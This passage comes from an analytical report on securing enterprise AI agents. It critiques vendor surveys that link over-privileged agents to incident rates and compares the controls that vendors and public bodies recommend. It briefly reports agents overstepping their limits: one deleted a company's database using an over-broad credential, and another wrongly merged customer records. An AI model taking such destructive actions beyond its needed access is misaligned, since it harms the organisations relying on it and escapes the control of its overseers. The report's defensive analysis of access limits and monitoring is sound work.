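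Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the overall rate of 59% implies that roughly 70% of the organisations were in the first. That matches the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person would get for the same job. With groups of about 145 and 60, the gap would be 59 points, give or take 12, which is too large to be due to chance. The mix of industries can't explain the whole gap either, because the lowest industry rate, 36% in media and entertainment, was still well above 17%.

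If Teleport did form its groups from that question, the labels are misleading. An AI system with the same access as a human employee would count as having least privilege. So would the provider's support agent, which could edit customer records only because someone had copied a human worker's permissions. Most of the "over-privileged" group (51 of the 70 percentage points) had only slightly more access than a person. It is hard to believe that such a small difference more than quadruples the chance of an incident.

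Hindsight probably explains part of the gap. A manager who has just investigated an incident knows which permissions the AI should never have had, while one who hasn't had an incident may not have looked. EMA's 94% shows how readily people assume that access is about right. Companies that use AI for more of their work may also give it more access, and both the heavier use and the wider access may lead to more incidents.

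Teleport, which sells identity and access controls, attributes the gap to excess access in its marketing. In the headline of its press release announcing the survey, Teleport (2026) says that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates, and Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, writes that applying least privilege cuts them by 4.5 times. The comparison is some evidence that people who had incidents often blame excess access, but 4.5 is not a credible estimate of how much removing that access would reduce a company's incidents.

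A third comparison shows the problem with treating such gaps as causal effects. FusionAuth's *New Research Reveals the More Confident Organizations Are in Their AI Security* (2026) reports a survey of 312 technology and security leaders. Among organisations that used a shared online identity service, 83% had confirmed incidents involving AI and identity, compared with 38% of those that ran their own. FusionAuth, which sells identity software that customers can run themselves, presents this gap as a reason to choose isolated systems.

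In the same survey, 84% of the organisations that were extremely confident in their AI security had an incident, compared with 17% of those that were not so confident. The confident ones typically had comprehensive policies and formal processes for managing agents. FusionAuth suggests that these companies deploy AI faster and that mature security programmes detect more of what goes wrong. Both explanations are more plausible than the idea that policies and formal processes cause incidents. Teleport's gap is also a correlation, so it doesn't by itself show that least privilege prevents incidents.

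Better detection can make a useful control look harmful in a survey. Suppose 60% of companies without the control have an incident and half of those notice, so 30% report one. The control cuts the true rate to 45%, but it also comes with better logs, so nine in ten affected companies notice. About 41% of companies with the control then report an incident, compared with 30% of those without it.

A company with several hundred agents could run a fairer test by tightening permissions for a random half of them first, logging all of them the same way, and counting incidents per agent for six months. None of the three surveys does anything like this.

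For some controls, though, the way they work is stronger evidence than any of these percentages. A credential without permission to delete a database can't be used to delete it. PocketOS would have kept its data if its agent's credential had worked only on the test system. But nobody has measured well how many of a typical company's incidents tighter access would stop.

### What vendors and public bodies recommend

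The companies behind these surveys recommend different things, and each recommendation leads to its own product.

| Company | Main recommendation | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security | Control agents through their identities | Software that finds agents and manages their identities and access |
| AvePoint | An agent management platform for policies, monitoring and audits | AgentPulse, which inventories and monitors agents |
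| Teleport | Least privilege, and fewer passwords and long-lived keys | Identity and access control for infrastructure |
| FusionAuth | Isolated identity systems under the customer's control | Identity software that customers can host themselves |

Simko of Token makes the strongest claim, that identity is "the only control plane that works". He argues that prompt filters, output limits and behaviour monitoring come too late, because the agent already has its access. He is right that nobody should rely on a written instruction to protect a database. But the provider's agent could have a perfect identity and exactly the right permissions and still merge the two Marias. A person or software would have to check the action to catch that. In a later article, VentureBeat criticises companies for putting identity ahead of isolation, because attackers and agents can both misuse valid credentials.

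The disagreement is partly about words. Simko's idea of identity includes an owner for each agent, permissions that match its purpose, a log of its actions and its removal when nobody needs it. AvePoint's management platform would include many of the same controls. To support the idea, AvePoint cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will spend more than $15 billion on such platforms by 2029. The forecast is about demand and isn't evidence that the platforms prevent incidents. A platform also has to connect to an agent before it can manage it, so it could also miss the billing clerk's forgotten agent.

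Public bodies, which have no product to sell, give broader advice. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, dated to May 2026 by *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026), sorts the risks into five kinds: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Token's remedy addresses privilege and accountability most directly and behaviour less so. NIST's draft paper by Booth and colleagues is narrower and, like Token, concentrates on agents' identity and authorisation. Its focus suggests that identity deserves attention for reasons other than Token's commercial interest.

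OpenAI sells agents rather than protection against them, so it has an interest in showing that companies can govern them. Its paper nevertheless recommends much the same combination of limiting access for each task, enforcing those limits before harm occurs, and letting people review or stop riskier actions.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit also prevents some useful work. Security chiefs worry about this, as the headline of Townsend (2026) reflects, *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*. The unpredictability that Booth and colleagues describe makes it hard to set limits that are strict enough without being too strict.

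Companies face a conflict between adopting AI quickly and keeping it secure. In a survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers by the identity security company Delinea, 90% of organisations were pressing their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (2026). In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. AvePoint found that 86% had delayed agents over data security or data management, by an average of almost six months. All three companies sell products that they say ease this conflict, so they have little reason to understate it.

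Some controls burden the provider far more than others. The provider loses nothing by hiding bank details from an agent that merges names and addresses, and very little by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. A limit of 200 merges an hour occasionally causes a delay. But approving all 300 merges on an ordinary night, at a minute each, would take a clerk five hours, and the clerk might as well merge the records by hand.
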